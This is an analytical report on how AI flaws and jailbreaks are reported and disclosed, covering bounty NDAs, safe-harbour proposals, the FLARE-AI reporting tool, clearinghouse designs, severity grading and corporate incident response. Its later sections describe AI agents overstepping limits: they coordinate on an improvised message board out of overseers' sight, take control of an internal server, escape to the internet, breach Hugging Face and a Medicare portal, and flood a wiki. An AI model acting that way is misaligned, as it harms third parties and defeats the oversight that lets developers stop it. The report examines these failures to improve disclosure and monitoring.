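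Non-disclosure agreements make it harder for anyone else to check. The agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties cover participants' findings indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw. They accept that publishing a jailbreak before a fix could help someone build a weapon, but an embargo of a few months would address that risk and still let researchers privately alert other affected companies. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

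### From safe harbour to a coordination centre

The current proposals grew out of a campaign for legal protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies make two voluntary promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they tested in good faith, in the public interest and in line with established disclosure practice. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from closing these researchers' accounts. Researchers need both because testing a safeguard usually means asking a model for something the usage policy forbids.

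The most important condition concerned who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had left that decision to their own "sole discretion", so a researcher who embarrassed either company depended on its goodwill.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller system that researchers tried out in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Participants received a model card, a document that set out the model's purpose and the scope of the test. They had to submit statistically valid reports, so a single odd answer was not enough, and an independent panel mediated disputes. Hundreds of people took part, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The exercise showed that outsiders can produce structured reports on this scale. It is weaker evidence that the system would work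 with companies that never asked for reports, since they may not accept a panel's ruling.

The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* combined these ideas. Its 34 authors included computer scientists, lawyers and security specialists. Longpre and Appel, two of the lead authors, summarise three main proposals.

The first is a standard flaw report. It identifies the system, gives the time of the problem, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists any policies the flaw violates. Tags help the recipient decide what to fix first.

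The second is an agreement between researchers and companies. Researchers would follow rules of engagement, which Stanford HAI summarises as doing no harm to users, protecting privacy and reporting responsibly. In return, companies would promise not to take legal action unless they had evidence that a researcher had broken those rules, so researchers would not have to prove their good intentions.

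The third is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, potentially including suppliers of training data, the developer, websites that host models, makers of apps built on the model and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the publication date and handle requests for more time. It would also keep a public record of known flaws and developers' responses, so that a company could not ignore a report indefinitely without the public knowing.

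### How CERT/CC handles a flaw in several products

CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated the reporting of software flaws since 1988. Suppose a researcher finds a weakness in code that five companies have built into their products. The researcher can report it once, to CERT/CC, whose staff then try to work out who uses the code and contact each company in confidence. Each company checks its own product and prepares a fix.

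The companies try to publish on the same date, because whoever publishes first also reveals the weakness in the other four products. CERT/CC then issues an advisory listing the affected products and what users should do. A company can ask for more time than CERT/CC's usual 45 days, but it can't suppress the finding indefinitely.

Coordination gets complicated when one company has a fix, another is still investigating and a third hasn't replied. Longpre and colleagues point to Vultron, a formal protocol for such cases. It tracks whether each company knows about the flaw, has a fix and has deployed it, and whether the public or attackers know too. Participants can then see, for instance, that an embargo is no longer useful because attackers are already using the flaw.

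AI models fit this process less well. A product either contains a software library or it doesn't, but the only way to find out whether a jailbreak affects another company's model may be to try it, which could breach that company's terms. Many models run only on the developer's servers, where the developer can change them without showing a new version number. The flaw may have disappeared by the time a coordinator tests it, and nobody outside the company can tell whether engineers fixed it.

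### What 12 reporting systems ask for

Before building their own reporting system, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing ones, including forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, security agencies' forms and public incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations.

One of the three anonymous routes was Anthropic's HackerOne form, which the researchers checked in July 2025. Anthropic has since closed its unpaid disclosure programme on HackerOne, so there may now be only two.

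The forms also ranged in length from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on the one from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. A researcher who wants to warn several organisations has to describe the same flaw several times under different headings. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Longer forms weren't always more useful. Developers told the researchers they need to know the exact model version and whether the person reporting a flaw used the model through a website, another company's product or an API. Most forms asked only for the model's name, or left the rest to a free-text box. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or planned to, although recipients consider this vital for deciding what to handle first.

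### Filing a report with FLARE-AI

On 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, an open-source website where people can write one report and send it to several organisations. Its designers consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, and some of the security researchers among them tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found.

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
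- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers determine which later questions appear. For example, a flaw that has caused no harm and is of no use to an attacker counts as a hazard, so its reporter isn't asked about attackers' methods.

If someone answers yes to the third question, the site does not accept a submission and directs them to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime even when the sender means to report it. Child-safety experts had warned that a reporting form could spread illegal images. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave any guidance on the subject.

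Everyone else fills in six core fields: a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. People who can provide more may see up to 30 fields in total, including steps to reproduce the flaw, how often it occurs, supporting files and any plans to publish.

The site then produces a JSON-LD file that other organisations' software can read. This format attaches a shared definition to each label, so a program can identify the affected model and the harm. In Longpre and colleagues' sample report, someone has extracted part of the inner workings of older OpenAI models through the company's public API. The file records the method, the high severity rating and the reporter's intention to publish within 30 days.

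Based on the answers, the site suggests developers, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and public databases as recipients. The reporter can choose among them or download the file without sending it to anyone. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally.

Reporters don't have to give a name or contact details. The reporter identifier is slightly confusing, though, because the sample file contains an email address. The designers describe protecting identifiers with a one-way hash, a calculation that turns an address into a code and is very hard to reverse. But unless the calculation includes a secret value, someone who suspects a particular person can hash that person's address and check whether the codes match.

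Much of the delivery system was unfinished at the July release. Zhu and colleagues describe the site as a demo that sends reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produces a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. Readers could therefore easily overestimate what FLARE-AI does from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description of it as routing reports directly into CERT/CC's process. The designers have not yet measured whether the site leads to more reports or quicker fixes. The site does not prepare reports in the form that regulators such as the European AI Office require.

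### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

FLARE-AI can deliver a report, but it can't make a company respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an organisation with more authority, though they begin with four changes that companies could make immediately:

1. Narrower non-disclosure agreements, which would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers.
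2. A public rubric for severity, detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. Researchers could ideally appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.
3. Reporting programmes that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
4. Regular sharing of jailbreaks and defences between companies.

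A new clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them with help from specialists, and notify affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. When the embargo ended, it would help researchers publish, pay them bounties funded by the participating companies, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each developer takes to fix them.

CNAS prefers to put the government in charge. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports, reproduce each attack and try it on other companies' models. They would judge how many kinds of request the attack unlocks, how long it keeps working during a conversation or task, how dangerous the results are and how easily it could spread. The response could range from a patch to cutting off public access.

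| | FLARE-AI | Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | CNAS's government process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Organisations the reporter selects | An independent body, which alerts companies and governments | CAISI and the NSA |
| Who grades severity | Each recipient | The independent body, with specialists | The government |
| Who decides on publication | Reporter and recipients | The independent body, after a limited embargo | The government |
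| Reporter's identity | Optional | Identity check | Not specified |
| Status | Demo released in July 2026 | Proposal | Proposal |

### Money, secrets and deadlines

A clearinghouse would need specialists who can tell whether a model's advice on a weapon would work, and it would have to handle automated submissions, as the bounties already do. If AI companies funded it, they would be paying the organisation that assesses their failures, and a company that disliked its assessments could leave. Fixed contributions agreed several years ahead would reduce the pressure to please funders. Government funding, on which CERT/CC has long relied, would remove the companies' influence but make the clearinghouse vulnerable to budget cuts.

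The clearinghouse would also hold some very dangerous material. It would need the prompt and the model's answers to check a jailbreak, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to host shared data for training safeguards as well. A thief who copied that archive could obtain methods that work on several companies' models, including some with no fix yet. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the danger of gathering flaws in one place. FLARE-AI avoids this danger by storing nothing, but the clearinghouse couldn't do the same because it has to reproduce attacks. It could at least delete full prompts once companies no longer need them.

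Under CNAS's plan, officials with experience guarding secrets would hold the material. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so some researchers may suspect it would rather use a hacking jailbreak than see it fixed. The identity check in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan would exclude anyone who needs to stay anonymous.

The length of the embargo is harder to set when several companies share a flaw. Suppose five developers each have a 90 per cent chance of fixing it within 30 days. If those chances are independent, all five will finish on time in only 59 per cent of cases. Waiting for the slowest company leaves users of all five without a warning, but publishing on day 30 may expose the users of any company that has not fixed the flaw.

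Opinion in software security is moving towards shorter embargoes. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the limit from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for others, for reports the company sends from January 2027. If a software maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days. The company argues that if one AI model can find a bug, someone using another model is increasingly likely to find it too, so the bug can no longer be expected to stay secret for three months. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will cut its own limit from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

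These limits apply to flaws that Anthropic reports to other organisations, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* points out. Participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty still need its permission to publish a jailbreak, even after a fix. There is a case for treating jailbreaks somewhat differently, because a published jailbreak may help people devise variations that get past the new filter, while a patch usually closes a software bug for good. But the argument about rediscovery also applies to jailbreaks, and is a reason not to keep them secret indefinitely.

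*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports on dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Alt Security, the firm that found the flaws, said that five it had identified publicly all had fixes, while many of those it had reported privately did not. This difference could mean that publicity produces fixes, which would support open disclosure, but it could equally mean that the researchers followed normal practice and waited for the fixes before going public.

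Companies have reasons both to join a clearinghouse and to stay out. Members would hear about more flaws, learn from one another's defences and face less risk of a frustrated researcher going public. But a report also creates a record that the company knew of a danger, which an injured person's lawyers could use in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this helps explain why some reports get no answer, including one that Barton-Cooper sent to SpaceXAI. They offer no direct evidence of the motive, and reports could also go unanswered because a company neglects its inbox.

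A clearinghouse would weaken the incentive to ignore reports, because it would keep its own dated record of the company receiving them. For the same reason, the companies that most need outside scrutiny may be the last to join voluntarily. Lawmakers could require membership, or a large customer such as the US government could make it a condition of its contracts.

### What the companies offer instead

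Google argues that a disclosure programme is not the right way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that users can mark an answer as unsafe but get no acknowledgement and cannot explain how they produced it. They also dispute Google's view of how hard jailbreaks are to fix, since some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of them. Either way, Google's engineers would learn more from a description of the attack than from a mark that the answer was unsafe.

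Anthropic has moved further towards open disclosure, at least on hacking. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure over Fable 5, since Anthropic's biology programme has much stricter terms. The subject matter may also explain some of the difference.

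Anthropic also relaxed its terms for Project Glasswing, in which selected companies use its Mythos model to find flaws in software. Partners had agreed to confidentiality protections, which Anthropic said they had asked for. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that they may now share what they find with other companies, governments, the media and the public. The change concerns flaws in other software, so it does not help people who have signed an agreement about jailbreaks.

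The companies can already share flaws with one another through an information-sharing agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This could solve much of the problem of flaws that affect several models, without a new organisation. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Without such figures, researchers who report a flaw to one member can't tell whether the others heard about it.

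Anthropic's draft framework for grading cyber jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners in the work. Graders score a jailbreak on four points and add up the results:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
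- how many kinds of target or attack it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the grading stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe weakness in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it that month would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the weakness.

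Graders may set the final level above the point total, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but not below it. This only partly limits a company's ability to play down a bad result, because its own staff may still award the points. The scale is still a draft and covers only hacking.

Under the fourth measure, availability, a technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and full marks if it is already public. This fairly describes the immediate risk, but a researcher who reports a jailbreak privately may receive a lower grade than one who posts the same jailbreak online. Any company that ties rewards to the scale would therefore have to leave this measure out.

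### What safe harbour can promise

A company that offers safe harbour gives up only its own right to sue or to close an account. If a test reaches another firm's software, that firm may still object, and prosecutors can bring a criminal case without the company's permission. The company also can't make it legal to possess child sexual abuse material. It can testify that it authorised the research, which would probably help, but the researcher would still need a lawyer.

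The promise may also not cover jailbreaks, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, because so many security programmes exclude them.

A dispute between Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral in October 2026 tested these limits. Former staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The startup tested Anthropic's systems under the company's bug bounty and reported its findings in early October.

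Cathedral said AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through third-party business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice, and had notified the software makers. It presented the result as a warning to every company in America.

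Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as more limited. Cathedral had reached some sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details for some customers and partners, but no model weights, source code or customer conversations. Anthropic said in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral's report and that it "shut off their access the same day". It added that the researchers had spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to other companies' products. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's account, Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security consequences and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems.

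Both companies had business reasons to favor their own accounts. Cathedral sells security services to federal agencies, and Anthropic was about to offer shares to the public. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. His assessment supports Cathedral on the importance of the flaw, but it doesn't show whether Cathedral followed the rules.

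The 2025 proposal would not have settled that either. It protects researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the rules, and Anthropic says they did. If Anthropic alone weighs that evidence, it is judging an intrusion into its own systems, which the 2024 proposal was meant to prevent. An independent panel like the one at DEF CON could examine both sides' records, but the companies would have to agree to it before the test began. Even a ruling in Cathedral's favour would not bind the firms whose software its agents had exploited, unless those firms had made the same promise.

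## Do reports reach the people who handle incidents?

A safe harbour removes one reason to keep quiet about a flaw, but the report still has to reach someone who can act on it. The person who reads a company's safety mailbox usually can't stop a test, and the report may never reach the engineer who can. Companies deal with this by declaring an incident, which takes a problem out of the normal queue and makes particular people responsible for it.

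Most of the public evidence about this process comes from OpenAI. Its models were involved in the most known cases of agents acting without permission, and it has published a detailed account of the worst one.

### From report to incident

In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company explains how it meets its duties under SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The framework summarises an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which covers incidents that OpenAI must report by law as well as others. A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents. A safety incident goes through five steps:

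1. Detection. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a support ticket, an external reporting form, a regulator or the press. It may also find one by reviewing activity on or off its platform.
2. Triage. Staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and alert the appropriate teams.
3. Investigation and containment. Response teams look for the root cause, work out how far the damage extends and try to limit it.
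4. Lasting fixes. Engineers address the root cause, and staff may hold a review of what went wrong.
5. External reporting. Staff check whether a law or voluntary commitment requires OpenAI to tell anyone, and whether it should do so anyway.

Under the written framework, a worried customer's message and an alarm from a monitoring tool lead to the same triage. But this part of the framework does not specify who may declare an incident, what the severity levels are, or who can stop a model. It also does not promise to tell the person who made the report what happened. Bounty hunters normally get an answer through the portal, and the staff policy sets targets for replying to misconduct reports, but neither applies to someone who fills in a feedback form.

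The framework puts external reporting last, although a victim may need a warning much sooner, for instance to replace stolen passwords. OpenAI can depart from this order in practice, as it did when it contacted Hugging Face early in its own investigation.

SB 53 also requires other large frontier developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it is harder to judge how well their plans work. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta found similar behaviour by their own agents in searches prompted by the Hugging Face breach. This suggests that neither monitoring nor staff had alerted the right people when those cases happened.

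### Where six warnings went

The table shows how far six warnings travelled. All but one concern OpenAI.

| Case | First known warning | Where it moved or stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktron's access to OpenAI's code | Report through the bug bounty | Went all the way to a fix |
| Universal jailbreak of a SpaceXAI model | Researcher's email, October 2025 | No visible progress after an automated reply |
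| Weak monitoring of tests at OpenAI | Two employees' emails to executives | Reached decision-makers, who went ahead |
| Signs of trouble before the Hugging Face breach | Internal team, late May 2026 | Reached on-call staff in June, who let the test continue |
| Agent posts on a German wiki | Wiki moderator, June 2026 | OpenAI treated them as a research matter and told nobody outside |
| Breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI's own review, by 12 August 2026 | Stalled before OpenAI wrote to the agency, and again in the agency's inbox |

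These cases can't show how often reports fail, because companies rarely publicise the reports they resolve. Suppose a company receives 200 serious reports in a year and mishandles four of them. If half of the failures become public but only one in a hundred of the successes, outsiders will hear of two failures and about two successes. They might conclude that half of all reports fail, when the true figure is 2 per cent. Outsiders could also underestimate the failure rate, since some failures stay hidden. The cases are more useful for finding weak points in the process.

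### Reports from outsiders

Hacktron's report had several advantages. It came through a channel meant for such reports, it concerned an ordinary software weakness, and its proof was a proposed change in OpenAI's private code repository. The researchers had also gained access to one employee's ChatGPT account. Rai writes that OpenAI carried out an internal security review and fixed the vulnerabilities.

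Other researchers with similar findings told the New York Times that OpenAI at first disregarded bugs they had found, which exposed employees' internal communications, company code and ChatGPT users' chat logs. These were also conventional vulnerabilities, so the difficulty of AI flaws doesn't explain the slow response. OpenAI disputes that it was slow.

The SpaceXAI report concerned a jailbreak, which the company's bounty excludes. The bounty's rules direct people reporting problems with a model to a separate safety email address, and Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025. The message included screenshots of several harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the only response was automated.

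An engineer may have read the message and blocked the technique without replying, but Barton-Cooper couldn't know that and so had no good basis for deciding whether to wait, try someone else at the company or alert a government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have generally needed personal contacts on the right team to get attention for a jailbreak. Most people who come across a dangerous answer don't have such contacts, though the head of a well-connected nonprofit may.

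### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools detected problems weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In a technical report published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI traces the first signs to training runs that spring, when agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal server meant to supply them with software packages. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

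It is unclear whether that team told anyone in security. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability and found that agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

By then the warning had reached the people who handle incidents, but they misjudged what they were looking at. Their mistake is easier to understand because hacking tests produce odd network activity by design, and stopping every such test would mean stopping many harmless ones.

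The server failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders opened a security incident, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server with tighter restrictions. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the underlying vulnerability to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Within a day agents had reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

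The July responders did much of what a good vulnerability procedure requires by closing the hole, telling the supplier and restarting the work. But the agents' persistence in trying to get around their restrictions was a larger problem, and repairing the server didn't change it. Someone who had followed the agents' notes since May might have seen this. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance at that time.

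Hugging Face itself found the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits monitoring software that uses language models to sort security alerts, and states that the company reported the attack to law enforcement. The company disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the connection with Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its likely role to Hugging Face that day and to the public on 21 July.

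OpenAI then moved quickly. It blocked the hacking test, shut down nearly all work involving that family of models by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. The company was therefore able to stop a model once it decided to. It concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly calls them warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

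### When the decision-makers already know

The two employees who emailed top executives months before the breach about poor monitoring reached the right people, but the executives put the launch date first. The employees told the New York Times that OpenAI added no security measures in response. Other staff said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security.

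The newspaper saw the messages, but its account of what happened afterwards relies on employees who spoke anonymously. In its own report, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have caught the initial activity and alerted security more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. But if it is roughly right, the kind of monitoring the employees wanted might have prevented the attack.

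The employees in this case needed someone who could overrule the executives, or at least require them to justify their decision to the board in writing. A faster hotline would not have helped. If a similar warning persuaded executives to delay a test, the public would probably never hear of it, because no breach would follow and journalists would have no reason to ask.

### New rules for stopping a test

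OpenAI's most important change after the breach was that security and research teams should pause an activity, rather than let it continue, if they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. The alerts come from software that reads the models' written reasoning and checks their actions for signs of misalignment, which OpenAI is expanding. The software should notify the teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.

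On 27 June, the default was to let the test continue unless the on-call staff had a reason to stop it. The new rule would make stopping the default. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

The company is adding a protocol for misalignment to its incident response plan. In its August report, OpenAI said that the protocol would define:

- which behaviours staff must escalate, such as attempts to get past a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, and how they should respond at each level of severity
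- which security, safety and other teams must take part
- who decides whether to pause the activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and restart

The incident section of the Frontier Governance Framework lacks most of these details. They would also have helped in July, when one group knew about the agents' behaviour and another was repairing the server. OpenAI described the protocol as a work in progress, so its value depends on who gets the authority to pause a test and whether that person is also responsible for the launch date.

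The protocol covers both automated alerts and misaligned behaviour that employees notice, but its 30-minute targets apply only to the alerts. An engineer who spots something strange in a test log has no similar assurance of a quick decision. The two employees' complaint would fit the protocol even less well, because they were warning that OpenAI had too little monitoring, which a monitor cannot detect.

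OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to review the models' behaviour independently. Korbak, Wang and Balesni recount in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company later dismissed two researchers who had worked on the investigation. OpenAI denies punishing them for raising concerns.

### Who tells the people affected

OpenAI appears to have contained the German wiki incident long before it told anyone. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) dates the agents' first successful post to 24 May. On 21 June, someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would. The posts stopped the next day, which suggests that someone at the company had discovered the activity and ended it.

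According to The Next Web, Reuters later reported that OpenAI's leaders had learned of the episode weeks before it became public in September. The leaders may have learned of it well after the staff who visited the wiki in June, but the reported timing is too imprecise to tell. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI's legal team had discouraged an investigation.

The delay came from how OpenAI classified the event. It had historically treated misalignment as a research question to discuss in publications, such as the documents that accompany new models. The company thought the wiki activity resembled behaviour it had already described there. The attack on Hugging Face had compromised two companies' security, so OpenAI handled it through the normal security process and announced it within a day of making the connection.

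Unlike a research finding, the incident had a victim to notify, a wiki moderator who spent part of June deleting the agents' pages. Some of the agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which suggested their origin but didn't prove it. If OpenAI had sent a message, the moderator would not have had to guess where the agents came from.

A team of outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective eventually disclosed the episode. The researchers were able to rebuild the deleted pages only because the wiki had kept its edit history. They found about 17,000 posts on the wiki, under more than 3,700 names, and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the company admitted some other incidents, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository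 of software packages, only after outsiders had reported them publicly.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI did tell the victim, but slowly and in a way that was easy to overlook. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaches the Medicare statistics portal |
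| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 14 September | After the weekend, they begin checking whether the vulnerability is real |
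| 15 September | They confirm it |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of the breach |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The first delay is partly understandable, because the company was searching records of billions of agent runs. The second is harder to excuse, although OpenAI may have spent some of that time working out what the agent had read.

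In its email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", explained that a model had already used it to read program files and settings, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But the email went to an inbox for tips, so agency staff handled it as a tip and spent days confirming a weakness that OpenAI's agent had already exploited. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* favours this kind of address when the company finds a flaw in someone else's software. That makes sense if nobody has used the flaw, but after an intrusion, OpenAI should also have telephoned the agency or Australia's national cybersecurity authorities.

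Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and said publicly that there had been no notification until 10 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The agency was partly to blame for the later delay, because it checked the inbox only once a day and took more than a week to inform the officials responsible for a national response. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

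By late September, OpenAI had notified "dozens" of third parties about improper activity by its agents and expected its review to take months. The Jerusalem Post reports that two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters it was locked down and shaped by company lawyers. Lawyers have good reason to check a notice before it goes out, but an affected organisation can often protect itself with a short, incomplete warning.

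### OpenAI's framework for publishing misalignment incidents

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set up a separate process for cases like the wiki. Employees who flag a suspected case can also ask for public disclosure, but technical staff decide, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

Investigators try to establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They then assign the case to one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes:

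| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex; may involve notifying third parties or a wider safety review | No fixed time |

The targets are a clear improvement for simple cases. OpenAI released its first six reports with the framework, and the earliest case dated from October 2025, about 11 months before publication. OpenAI also plans to publish some reports before it finishes investigating or finds a remedy, if other researchers could use the information.

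The cases most likely to matter to outsiders have no deadline. An incident that affects another organisation may well need a larger investigation, and Rai notes that security, legal and responsible-disclosure requirements take priority in serious cases involving third parties. OpenAI could still set a deadline for privately warning the victim, even if it can't set one for telling the public because the victim's systems may still be open to attack.

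OpenAI's criteria for choosing cases could also have kept the wiki secret. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) lists the priorities as new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. OpenAI had justified its silence about the wiki by saying the behaviour was not new. A technical reviewer could still reach that conclusion under the framework, although OpenAI has promised to err on the side of transparency when it is unsure how much a case matters. It also plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

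OpenAI invites employees to flag cases for publication. Outsiders can send a tip through a feedback form or the other general routes in the Frontier Governance Framework, but they appear to have no equivalent way to propose a case. This is a strange omission after an episode that outsiders brought to light. OpenAI could let people affected by its agents request a published report, and give a reason when it refuses.

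### Legal deadlines and the events they miss

SB 53 and the EU's code of practice set deadlines for companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadline is counted from when the company discovers the incident under SB 53, or from when it becomes aware of the incident under the code.

| Rules | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
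| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days | Cal OES |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and national authorities |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office and national authorities |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days | AI Office and national authorities |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office and national authorities |

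The attack on Hugging Face probably counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code. OpenAI recognised its agents' likely involvement on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. It is less clear whether the attack was a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. Nobody died or was physically injured, and the damage was far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The attack could then qualify only under the category for models that deceive their developer, which excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. This test was meant to measure hacking ability, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applies.

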